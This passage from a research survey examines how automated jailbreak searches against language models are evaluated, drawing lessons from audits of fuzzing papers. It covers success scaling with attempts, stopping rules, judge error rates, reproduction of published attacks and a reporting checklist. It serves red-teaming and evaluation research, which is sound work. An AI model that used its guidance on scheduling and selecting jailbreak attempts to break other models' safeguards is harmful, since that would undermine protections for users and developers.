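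Biroli's alternative model gives each prompt its own barrier and adds a random barrier for each altered version of the prompt. When fitted to the first 100 attempts, it predicted the remaining share up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. A rival model that leads to a fixed power law was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two target models.

Earlier researchers had also reported that success speeds up at very large budgets. Biroli attributes this speedup to short lists of prompts. Once only the hardest prompt remains, the end of the curve reflects that prompt alone. Testers should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from the last few successes in a campaign.

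These experiments used small open models, and most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, at a level chosen to make 1% to 5% of attempts succeed. A commercial model that refuses nearly everything may behave differently.

The judge's errors are a larger worry. When people checked the responses from one target model that Biroli's main judge had flagged as harmful, only 14% actually were. For a second judge the figure was 79%, and Biroli's model still forecast well with that judge's verdicts. But in a long search on a resistant model, false alarms can outnumber real successes even if their rate is low, as they could with GPTFuzzer's judge.

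*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N result means little unless the prompt or the target's behaviour varies between attempts, because a fixed prompt sent to a model with deterministic output gets the same response every time. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses per question by N. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments.

The paper also estimates simply how long a search takes. If a tester has stored M attempts on a question and k of them succeeded, the first success comes on average at attempt (M + 1)/(k + 1) when the attempts are in random order. Four successes in 100 attempts give 101/5, or about 20. It takes the median over questions with at least one success, so the hardest questions don't affect the result.

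### Deciding when to stop

To decide whether to continue, a tester needs to know the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt will succeed on a question that is still unsolved. If the share of questions unsolved after N attempts falls as a power of N with exponent b, the hazard is about b/N, so the next success takes about N/b more attempts. With an exponent of 0.5, that is 200 attempts after the first 100 and 2,000 after the first 1,000. The tester can stop when another jailbreak is not worth that many attempts.

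*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same branch of statistics, survival analysis, to attacks on AI agents. Its tool tries up to ten strategies for each harmful task, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and stops at the first success. The discovery function Dis(s) is the share of tasks jailbroken by strategy s. Tasks that survive all ten strategies are censored, which means the tester knows only that a jailbreak would take more than ten, if one is possible at all.

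Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve in one number, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, which is the sum of Dis(1) through Dis(10). If two searches both end at 60%, but one gets there with its first strategy while the other gains six points with each of its ten, their totals are 6.0 and 3.3. The totals also reflect how much of the budget each search used, which was an average of 4.6 strategies per task for the first and 7.3 for the second.

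Doubling the limit from five strategies to ten raised the average score by a modest 3.3 to 4.9 points on the five models Talokar and colleagues tested. The score measures how much of each harmful task the agent completed. Whether the gain justifies five more conversations for every unsolved task depends on what the tester needs. A tester comparing models could have separated the weakest from the strongest with five strategies.

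In the attack-scheduling experiments on GPT-5.2, the combined policy had jailbroken 33.2% of questions after three attempts and 34.6% after five when Llama Guard was the defense. Stopping at three would have cut the total number of attempts by about a third and lowered the success rate by 1.4 percentage points. The fourth and fifth attempts were worth making when there was no added defense and the policy was sorting by past success. They made up little more than a fifth of all attempts and raised the success rate by eight points.

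A flat discovery curve doesn't prove that the target has no weaknesses left. Under Llama Guard, sorting by past success found nothing new after its third attempt, and a tester watching only that curve could have concluded that 19% was the limit. The combined policy had reached 33.2% by the same point with the same 30 attacks. Before stopping, a tester should try a few attacks from further down the list that are unlike the ones that have just failed.

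## Audits of how fuzzers and jailbreak searches are evaluated

Many of the jailbreak experiments described so far consist of one run against one model, scored by one judge. Fuzzing papers have long had similar weaknesses. Several groups of researchers have reviewed those papers to count how common each weakness is and measure how much it can change a result. Most of these weaknesses have a direct counterpart in jailbreak search. Reliance on a judge has no direct counterpart in fuzzing, because there is rarely doubt about whether a program crashed.

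### Two audits of fuzzing papers

Klees and colleagues re-tested AFLFast as part of an audit of 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018, and found problems in all 32 evaluations. Seventeen papers do not state how many times the researchers ran each experiment, and Klees and colleagues suspect it was once. Of the other 15, only three show how much the results varied between runs, and none of those three includes a statistical test. Klees and colleagues recommended running each fuzzer many times for at least 24 hours, trying several sets of seeds, applying a statistical test, and counting bugs instead of crashes.

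Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked in *SoK* whether later researchers had followed this advice. They collected 289 fuzzing papers published at seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and read a random 150 of them closely.

| Weakness | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of how much runs varied | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
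| No standard benchmark | 61% |
| Fewer than 10 runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
| No disclosure of the actual starting seeds | 50% |
| Runs shorter than 23 hours | 27% |
| No comparison with at least one relevant competitor | 20% |

The advice about running time caught on best, since more than half of the papers include a 24-hour experiment.

Schloegel and colleagues also checked what happened to the bugs the papers reported. Researchers like to cite CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as proof that their fuzzer works on real programs. Of 339 CVEs from 35 papers, developers had acknowledged 145 and fixed 143. They had ignored another 69, and 37 were invalid, mostly because they were duplicates or the developers had rejected the report. The catalogue still had no public details for the remaining 88. One paper claimed seven vulnerabilities in the JavaScript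 engines of major browsers. The developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

### Reproducing published results

Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. They picked papers whose evaluation had caught their attention, so their results don't estimate the failure rate in the field. Some of the differences between the reported and reproduced results were large. FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, had reportedly covered 33% more code than its competitor on one engine, but they measured 2% less. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of the competitor.

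Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, did something similar for jailbreaks on a larger scale. Their system uses language-model agents to read a paper, write a working version of its attack and check the code against the description. It then measures the attack's success rate on the model and questions that the paper used, with the same judge where possible. Across 30 attacks, the copies' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals'.

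That average looks nearly perfect because large errors in both directions cancel out. The typical gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points. The 30 copies ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and six were off by more than ten points.

The procedure also corrected errors in only one direction. When a copy fell more than ten points short of the published rate, a more capable agent tried to repair it. Repairs to six attacks narrowed their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the average across all 30 attacks would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. Nobody repaired the copies that scored too high, even though the one that gained 20 points did so partly by retrying failed prompts more persistently, which makes it a slightly different attack.

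Fang and colleagues also measured how details missing from a paper affect an attack's success rate. For five attacks, the agents wrote one version from the paper alone and another with access to the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers reported 77.0%. For one attack the difference was 49 points. The five include some of the attacks whose copies had most exceeded the published rates, so the average difference may be smaller for other papers. Still, a 20-point difference from unstated defaults and retry rules is more than three times the six-point lead of GPTFuzzer's tree search over UCB.

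### Single runs

In the re-test by Klees and colleagues, AFL's best run on FFmpeg found about 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst found about 150. A researcher who happened to get those two runs would have concluded that AFL was clearly better. The medians of 30 runs differed by only 13 crashes, which could easily be chance.

Most fuzzing papers that use a statistical test use the Mann-Whitney U test. It ranks the runs of both fuzzers together and calculates how likely a separation at least as large as the observed one would be if the fuzzers were equally good. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the fuzzers. In two of them, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, so even a perfect separation has a 10% probability of arising by chance, and three runs can never reach the usual 5% threshold. With five runs each, a perfect separation has a probability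 of 0.8%, but a little overlap is enough to miss the threshold. Schloegel and colleagues found 22 papers that applied the test to five runs or fewer.

In jailbreak search, the number of runs needed depends on whether the questions share a pool of templates. When each question has its own campaign and a fresh pool, every campaign is a separate search, so 100 of them already show how much luck matters. In a multi-question campaign, all the questions share one pool, and a lucky mutant early on can raise the success rate for every question. The whole campaign therefore counts as one run, however many questions it includes. GPTFuzzer's comparison of selection rules used one such campaign for each rule. In the attack-scheduling experiments, where later questions depend on the results of earlier ones, changing the question order alone moved Thompson sampling's results by several points.

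Talokar and colleagues report margins of error for their attacks on AI agents. They calculate them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and measuring how much the average varies. One model, for example, scored 72.7, plus or minus 4.1 points. But the 176 prompts consist of four versions of each of 44 tasks. If the resampling treats the four versions as unrelated, the true margins are wider.

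### Short or unequal budgets

The AFL and AFLFast curves for nm crossed between six and 24 hours, and a larger study suggests this is common. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each pairing of fuzzer and program. The fuzzers' ranking after one hour agreed moderately with the final ranking, and agreement was very strong by 12 hours.

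Jailbreak search has no natural equivalent of the 24-hour run used in fuzzing evaluations. GPTFuzzer's overall success rate was far below TurboFuzzLLM's at 4,000 queries but much closer at 20,000, so a comparison at one budget can overstate or understate the difference between two methods. Plotting success against queries avoids this problem and requires no extra queries, because a long campaign includes the results of every shorter one.

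It is hard to give competing fuzzers equal budgets. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that divided computing resources unequally. In four of them, the new fuzzer had preparation time that was not counted towards its budget, and in another it had twice as many processor cores as its competitors. *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examines preparation time in directed fuzzing, where a fuzzer tries to trigger one particular bug as fast as possible. Many directed fuzzers analyse the program in advance, and the analysis sometimes takes longer than the fuzzing. Most of the 14 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed leave this time out of the comparison.

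The same thing happens when a jailbreak search starts from already tested templates. GPTFuzzer's average of 22 queries when starting from the best five templates excludes the 7,700 queries used to identify them.

Researchers also have to decide which resource to hold equal in a comparison. One of the eight papers gave every fuzzer the same number of program runs, which Schloegel and colleagues consider unfair because it favors slow fuzzers. Jailbreak papers usually do the same by giving every search the same number of queries. Queries are a sensible limit if the provider blocks heavy users. But a query count doesn't show when a search uses ten times as many tokens to write each prompt, so a paper can report tokens as well.

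Directed fuzzing is the closest software match to a single-question jailbreak campaign, since both stop at the first success and often run out of budget before reaching it. Kim and colleagues note that the Mann-Whitney U test cannot properly account for runs that time out. They recommend survival analysis, which Talokar and colleagues apply to jailbreaks. With it, a comparison of jailbreak searches can include unsolved questions without counting them as solved on the last query.

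### Undisclosed seeds

In half of the papers that Schloegel and colleagues read, the researchers did not disclose which seeds they used, and in eight they gave different fuzzers different seeds. Schloegel and colleagues looked closely at PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in more than one language. In its published files for one image library, PolyFuzz starts with 58 seed files and a competing fuzzer starts with 39. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's seeds cover 814 transitions and the competitor's cover 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that all the fuzzers had used the same seeds in the actual experiments, but they had not kept the files.

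Starting templates matter at least as much in jailbreak search. In GPTFuzzer's single-question campaigns, a query was about 35 times as likely to succeed when the search started from the best five templates as when it started from the 47 that had never worked before.

Publishing jailbreak templates carries a risk that publishing image files doesn't, because people with bad intentions can use a working jailbreak. Yu and colleagues share their generated templates only with researchers who have a verified academic email address. Researchers who withhold their templates can still report the templates' source, number and selection method. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, so that anyone who later obtains the templates can confirm they are the same ones.

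The most useful single figure is the success rate of the starting templates without any mutation. Schloegel and colleagues similarly recommend that fuzzing papers report how much code the starting seeds cover, so that readers don't credit the fuzzer with that coverage. Yu and colleagues report that the best five human-written templates jailbroke 47% of the questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat before the search began, so about half of GPTFuzzer's 87% success rate came from the search.

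### Weak baselines

A new fuzzer can beat its competitors for reasons unrelated to the idea its paper presents. DARWIN, which won a distinguished paper award, uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust how often it applies each mutation operator. Schloegel and colleagues built a version that differed only in making these adjustments at random, and found no statistically significant difference between the two. DARWIN still ranked above AFL, but the evolutionary algorithm may not have contributed to that result.

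Random choice is the right baseline for a jailbreak scheduler too, as long as the operators, judge and starting templates stay the same. They do in GPTFuzzer's comparison of selection rules, but the random version of TemplateFuzz also randomises the choice of operators.

Researchers need to set up competing methods as carefully as their own. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that DARWIN's evaluation used a version of one competitor that could apply only some of its mutation operators. When they tested the original version, they did not see the large drop in performance that DARWIN's paper reports. The Jailbreak Foundry results suggest that the risk of comparing against a weakened competitor is high for jailbreaks. If careful copies miss the published success rate by 5.7 points on average, a new search that beats its own copy of GPTFuzzer by five points may be ahead only because the copy is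 flawed.

### Few targets

Schloegel and colleagues counted 753 different programs across the 150 papers, and 576 of them appear in only one paper. The average paper tests about nine programs. The choice of programs matters because fuzzers can rank differently from one program to another.

*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well fuzzer rankings on one set of programs predict rankings on another. It split a benchmark's programs at random into two groups of equal size, ranked the fuzzers on each group and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, then averaged the result over up to 10,000 different splits. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With a single FuzzBench program in each group, the average correlation for bug counts was 0.07, so knowing which fuzzer finds the most bugs in one program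 is almost no help in predicting which will find the most in another. For code coverage, the average was 0.31 with one program in each group and 0.72 with five.

Models differ at least as much as programs do. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with the same questions and judge. One attack succeeded on every question with one model and on no questions with another. The best type of search also depended on the model. On one model, attacks that write many candidates and keep the best had an average success rate of 51%, while those that refine a prompt using the model's responses averaged 27%. On another, the averages were 45% and 72%. These attacks also differ in how they disguise the request, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the search. But a researcher who tested only one of these two models could have concluded that either type was better, depending on which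 model they used.

GPTFuzzer compared selection rules on one model. Adding more questions would make that result more precise but would not show whether the tree search is better on other models.

### Coverage as a substitute for bugs

Many programs contain few bugs that a fuzzer can find in a day, so researchers often compare fuzzers by how much code they cover. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested whether coverage is a fair substitute for bug counts, using ten fuzzers. The average correlation between code coverage and the number of bugs found was 0.91, but the correlation between the fuzzers' rankings on the two measures was only 0.50.

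The 0.91 correlation comes from following each fuzzer over time. Coverage and bug count can only go up during a campaign, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. The ranking instead compares fuzzers with one another at the same moment. Even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs, usually on 10% to 20% of the programs.

This looked like a reason to distrust coverage for a few years, until Madadi and colleagues, including Böhme, found that bug counts were the less reliable measure. Each figure in the table is the average correlation between rankings on two random halves of a benchmark.

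| How they ranked the fuzzers on each half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on both | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted the bug ranking on other programs better than bug counts did. Statisticians usually correct for this kind of noise by dividing the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For FuzzBench this gives 0.63 / √(0.84 × 0.37), or 1.13. A value near or above 1 means that noise could explain the whole disagreement between the measures. For Magma the result is 0.89, so there may be some real difference between covering code and finding bugs.

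Magma's bug counts are more reliable because its designers made sure there were many bugs to find. They took 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back into current versions of seven programs (*Magma*, 2020). The collection has since grown to 138 bugs in nine programs. Each bug has a small check that records when an input reaches the faulty code and when it triggers the bug. Hazimeh and Herrera (2026) stress this distinction in *The Impact of Magma*, because a fuzzer can execute a faulty line many times without supplying the values that make it fail.

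A list of known bugs is also biased, because it leaves out bugs that no one has found and may favor the methods that found the rest. Artificial bugs are a worse basis for evaluation. Schloegel and colleagues report that researchers now consider LAVA-M, a benchmark of automatically inserted bugs, flawed because its bugs are too easy to find. Anyone who built a jailbreak version of the Magma benchmark by training a model to have a known number of weaknesses would have to avoid making them too easy to find.

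A fuzzer can also look good because researchers score it by the signal that guides it. EcoFuzz, the bandit-based fuzzer, found more paths than its competitors, and its scheduler is designed to increase that number. When Schloegel and colleagues measured branch coverage instead, EcoFuzz did worse than AFL and AFLFast on two of three programs. FishFuzz tracked coverage of both the program and the extra code that a bug-detection tool adds to it. An improved version of FishFuzz led AFL++ by 8.4% when the measurement included that extra code, but by only 1.7% when it didn't.

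GPTFuzzer uses the same classifier to decide which templates join the pool and to calculate the final success rate. A template that the classifier wrongly scores as successful can therefore enter the pool and also inflate the reported result. A second judge not used in the search would catch some of these errors.

### Duplicate findings

Klees and colleagues measured duplication among crashing inputs for cxxfilt, which converts the coded function names in compiled programs back into readable ones. AFL and AFLFast had found 57,142 inputs that AFL counted as unique crashes based on their coverage. They ran every one of these inputs on 812 later versions of the program. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they concluded that the change had fixed its bug. They also read each such change to check that it fixed only one bug, and had to split one change into five.

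Nine patches accounted for all the crashes except those from 98 inputs that still crashed the newest version and four that stopped crashing after seemingly unrelated changes. Three of the nine bugs caused about 98% of the crashes, while the rarest caused two crashes. Every run found those three common bugs, but none found all nine.

In the re-test on cxxfilt, AFLFast found more than twice as many crashes as AFL but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant.

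Many researchers remove duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were active when the program crashed. Klees and colleagues compared the last three functions and got 595 groups for the nine bugs. The method also hid bugs, because about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug, and one of the nine never had a group to itself. Human judgment still seems necessary, since Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman used software to reduce 341,595 bug reports to 409, and two engineers then reduced those to 235.

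The right unit to count is less obvious in a jailbreak search. The attack success rate counts questions, so one template that works on all 100 questions scores 100%, even though all 100 successes may exploit the same weakness. Counting templates can also overcount weaknesses, because a search can produce hundreds of paraphrases of one template that works. Grouping prompts by wording resembles grouping crashes by stack trace and would probably lead to the same two errors, separating very different texts that exploit the same weakness and merging similar texts that exploit different ones.

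In software, two inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal fix stops both. The equivalent for a model would be to train it to refuse one jailbreak and see which others stop working. But training affects a model's behavior much more broadly than a patch affects a program's. Rainbow Teaming retrained a model on most of its prompts, and almost all the others stopped working too. By the patch rule, all those prompts would count as one flaw, yet a new search still jailbroke the retrained model 39% of the time. With less training, fewer of the prompts would have stopped working, and the count of flaws would have been higher.

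Even without an agreed unit for counting weaknesses, a researcher can report the smallest number of templates that together account for all the successes. If three templates cover every jailbroken question, the search has probably not found 90 different weaknesses. Finding this number is a set-cover problem, like corpus minimization, and requires only the judge's verdict for each template on each question.

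### Judge errors

When a program crashes, the operating system reports it, and the tester can usually confirm the crash by running the same input again. Fuzzing researchers therefore seldom disagree about whether a crash happened, though they do disagree about which bug caused it and whether it matters. The nearest equivalent to judge error in jailbreak evaluation is in directed fuzzing, where researchers must decide whether a crash came from the bug they were looking for. Kim and colleagues found that small changes in this decision rule can substantially change a fuzzer's measured speed. Only five of the 14 papers they reviewed describe the rule well enough for others to reproduce it.

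A jailbreak search requires this kind of decision for every response. Yu and colleagues compared five judges on 1,540 ChatGPT responses that they had labelled by hand. The last column of the table shows how many jailbreaks each judge would report if it made errors at the same rates on 100 responses, 20 of which were jailbreaks.

| Judge | Real jailbreaks recognised | Other responses wrongly flagged | Reported success rate when the true rate is 20% |
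|---|---|---|---|
| Matching common refusal phrases | 34.3% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12.7% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 8.2% | 25.1% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.1% | 2.7% | 21.0% |

The same attack would therefore have a 5% success rate in one paper and a 27% success rate in another. RoBERTa had an advantage in this test because Yu and colleagues had trained it on the same model's responses to the same templates, with only the questions changed. Its error rates may not carry over to other targets, which respond differently.

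Published success rates are hard to compare when the responses were scored by different judges. For three of the 30 attacks that Jailbreak Foundry reproduced, the original papers used human judges. Jailbreak Foundry used GPT-4o instead, so the change of judge may explain part of the difference between the original and reproduced success rates.

False alarms are especially harmful to a search that stops at its first success, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of refusals and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is

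1 − (1 − f)^n.

At RoBERTa's rate of 2.71%, the chance of at least one false success is 45% after 22 attempts. After 500 attempts, the chance of having none is about one in a million.

The false-alarm rate must have been much lower than 2.71% in GPTFuzzer's hardest test. The search started from the 47 templates that had never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it left 25 of the 46 resistant questions unsolved after 500 queries each. At a rate of 2.71%, false alarms alone would have produced a reported success on all 46.

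The 25 questions with no reported success limit how high the false-alarm rate could have been. Suppose that all 21 reported successes were false alarms. Then 25 of the 46 questions, or 54%, went through 500 queries without a false alarm, and solving (1 − f)^500 = 0.54 gives a false-alarm rate f of about 0.12% per query, less than a twentieth of the rate on the validation data. If some of the successes were real, the rate was lower. Allowing for chance in a sample of 46 questions raises the upper limit to about 0.2%.

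This calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every question, but its errors probably cluster. It may never misclassify a flat refusal but often misclassify a response that follows the template before declining. Some questions would then produce false successes quickly, while others would never produce any. Rerunning the judge on the same response doesn't correct these errors, because a classifier like RoBERTa gives the same verdict each time.

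Clustered errors also make it risky to apply the low ceiling to other campaigns. Templates that have never worked probably draw mostly flat refusals, while the best five are more likely to draw partial refusals, which resemble the borderline responses in the validation data. Starting from those five, GPTFuzzer reported a success about once every 22 queries. The published results are consistent with any false-alarm rate from 0.12% to 2.71%, which would make between about 3% and 60% of these successes false.

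Reading the responses could settle this. For a random sample of 50 reported successes, the margin of error on the share that are real is at most 14 percentage points. That would have been enough to distinguish 3% from 60%. It would also have shown that the main judge in Biroli's experiments was unreliable on one model, where only 14% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

If a researcher knows a judge's error rates on the target in question, the reported success rate can be corrected. For one response per question, with t as the share of real jailbreaks the judge recognises, f as the share of other responses it wrongly flags and r as the reported rate, the true rate is

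(r − f) / (t − f).

The correction lowers GPT-4's reported 25.1% in the table to (25.1 − 8.2) / (92.5 − 8.2), or 20%. It fails if the error rates come from a different model and is very imprecise when the true rate is close to zero.

### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| The number of complete campaigns and the result of each | On FFmpeg, single runs ranged from about 150 to 550 crashes when the medians were nearly equal |
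| Success at several budgets, with unsolved questions included | Fuzzer rankings after one hour agreed only moderately with those after 23 |
| All preparation, in queries and in tokens or computing time | GPTFuzzer's average of 22 queries leaves out 7,700 earlier ones |
| The source, number and selection of starting templates, and their success rate without mutation | The choice of templates changed GPTFuzzer's success per query by a factor of about 35 |
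| A baseline that differs only in the claimed improvement | Random adjustments did as well as DARWIN's evolutionary algorithm |
| Separate results for several models | One attack in Jailbreak Foundry ranged from 0% to 100% across ten models |
| The fewest templates that account for all the successes | Nine patches stopped nearly all of 57,142 "unique" crashes |
| A judge that did not guide the search, and its error rates on hand-labelled responses from the same target | Five judges would report between 5% and 27% for a true rate of 20% |
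| The code, model version and retry rules, shared with vetted researchers if not with everyone | Access to the original code changed the success rate of copied attacks by 20 points on average |
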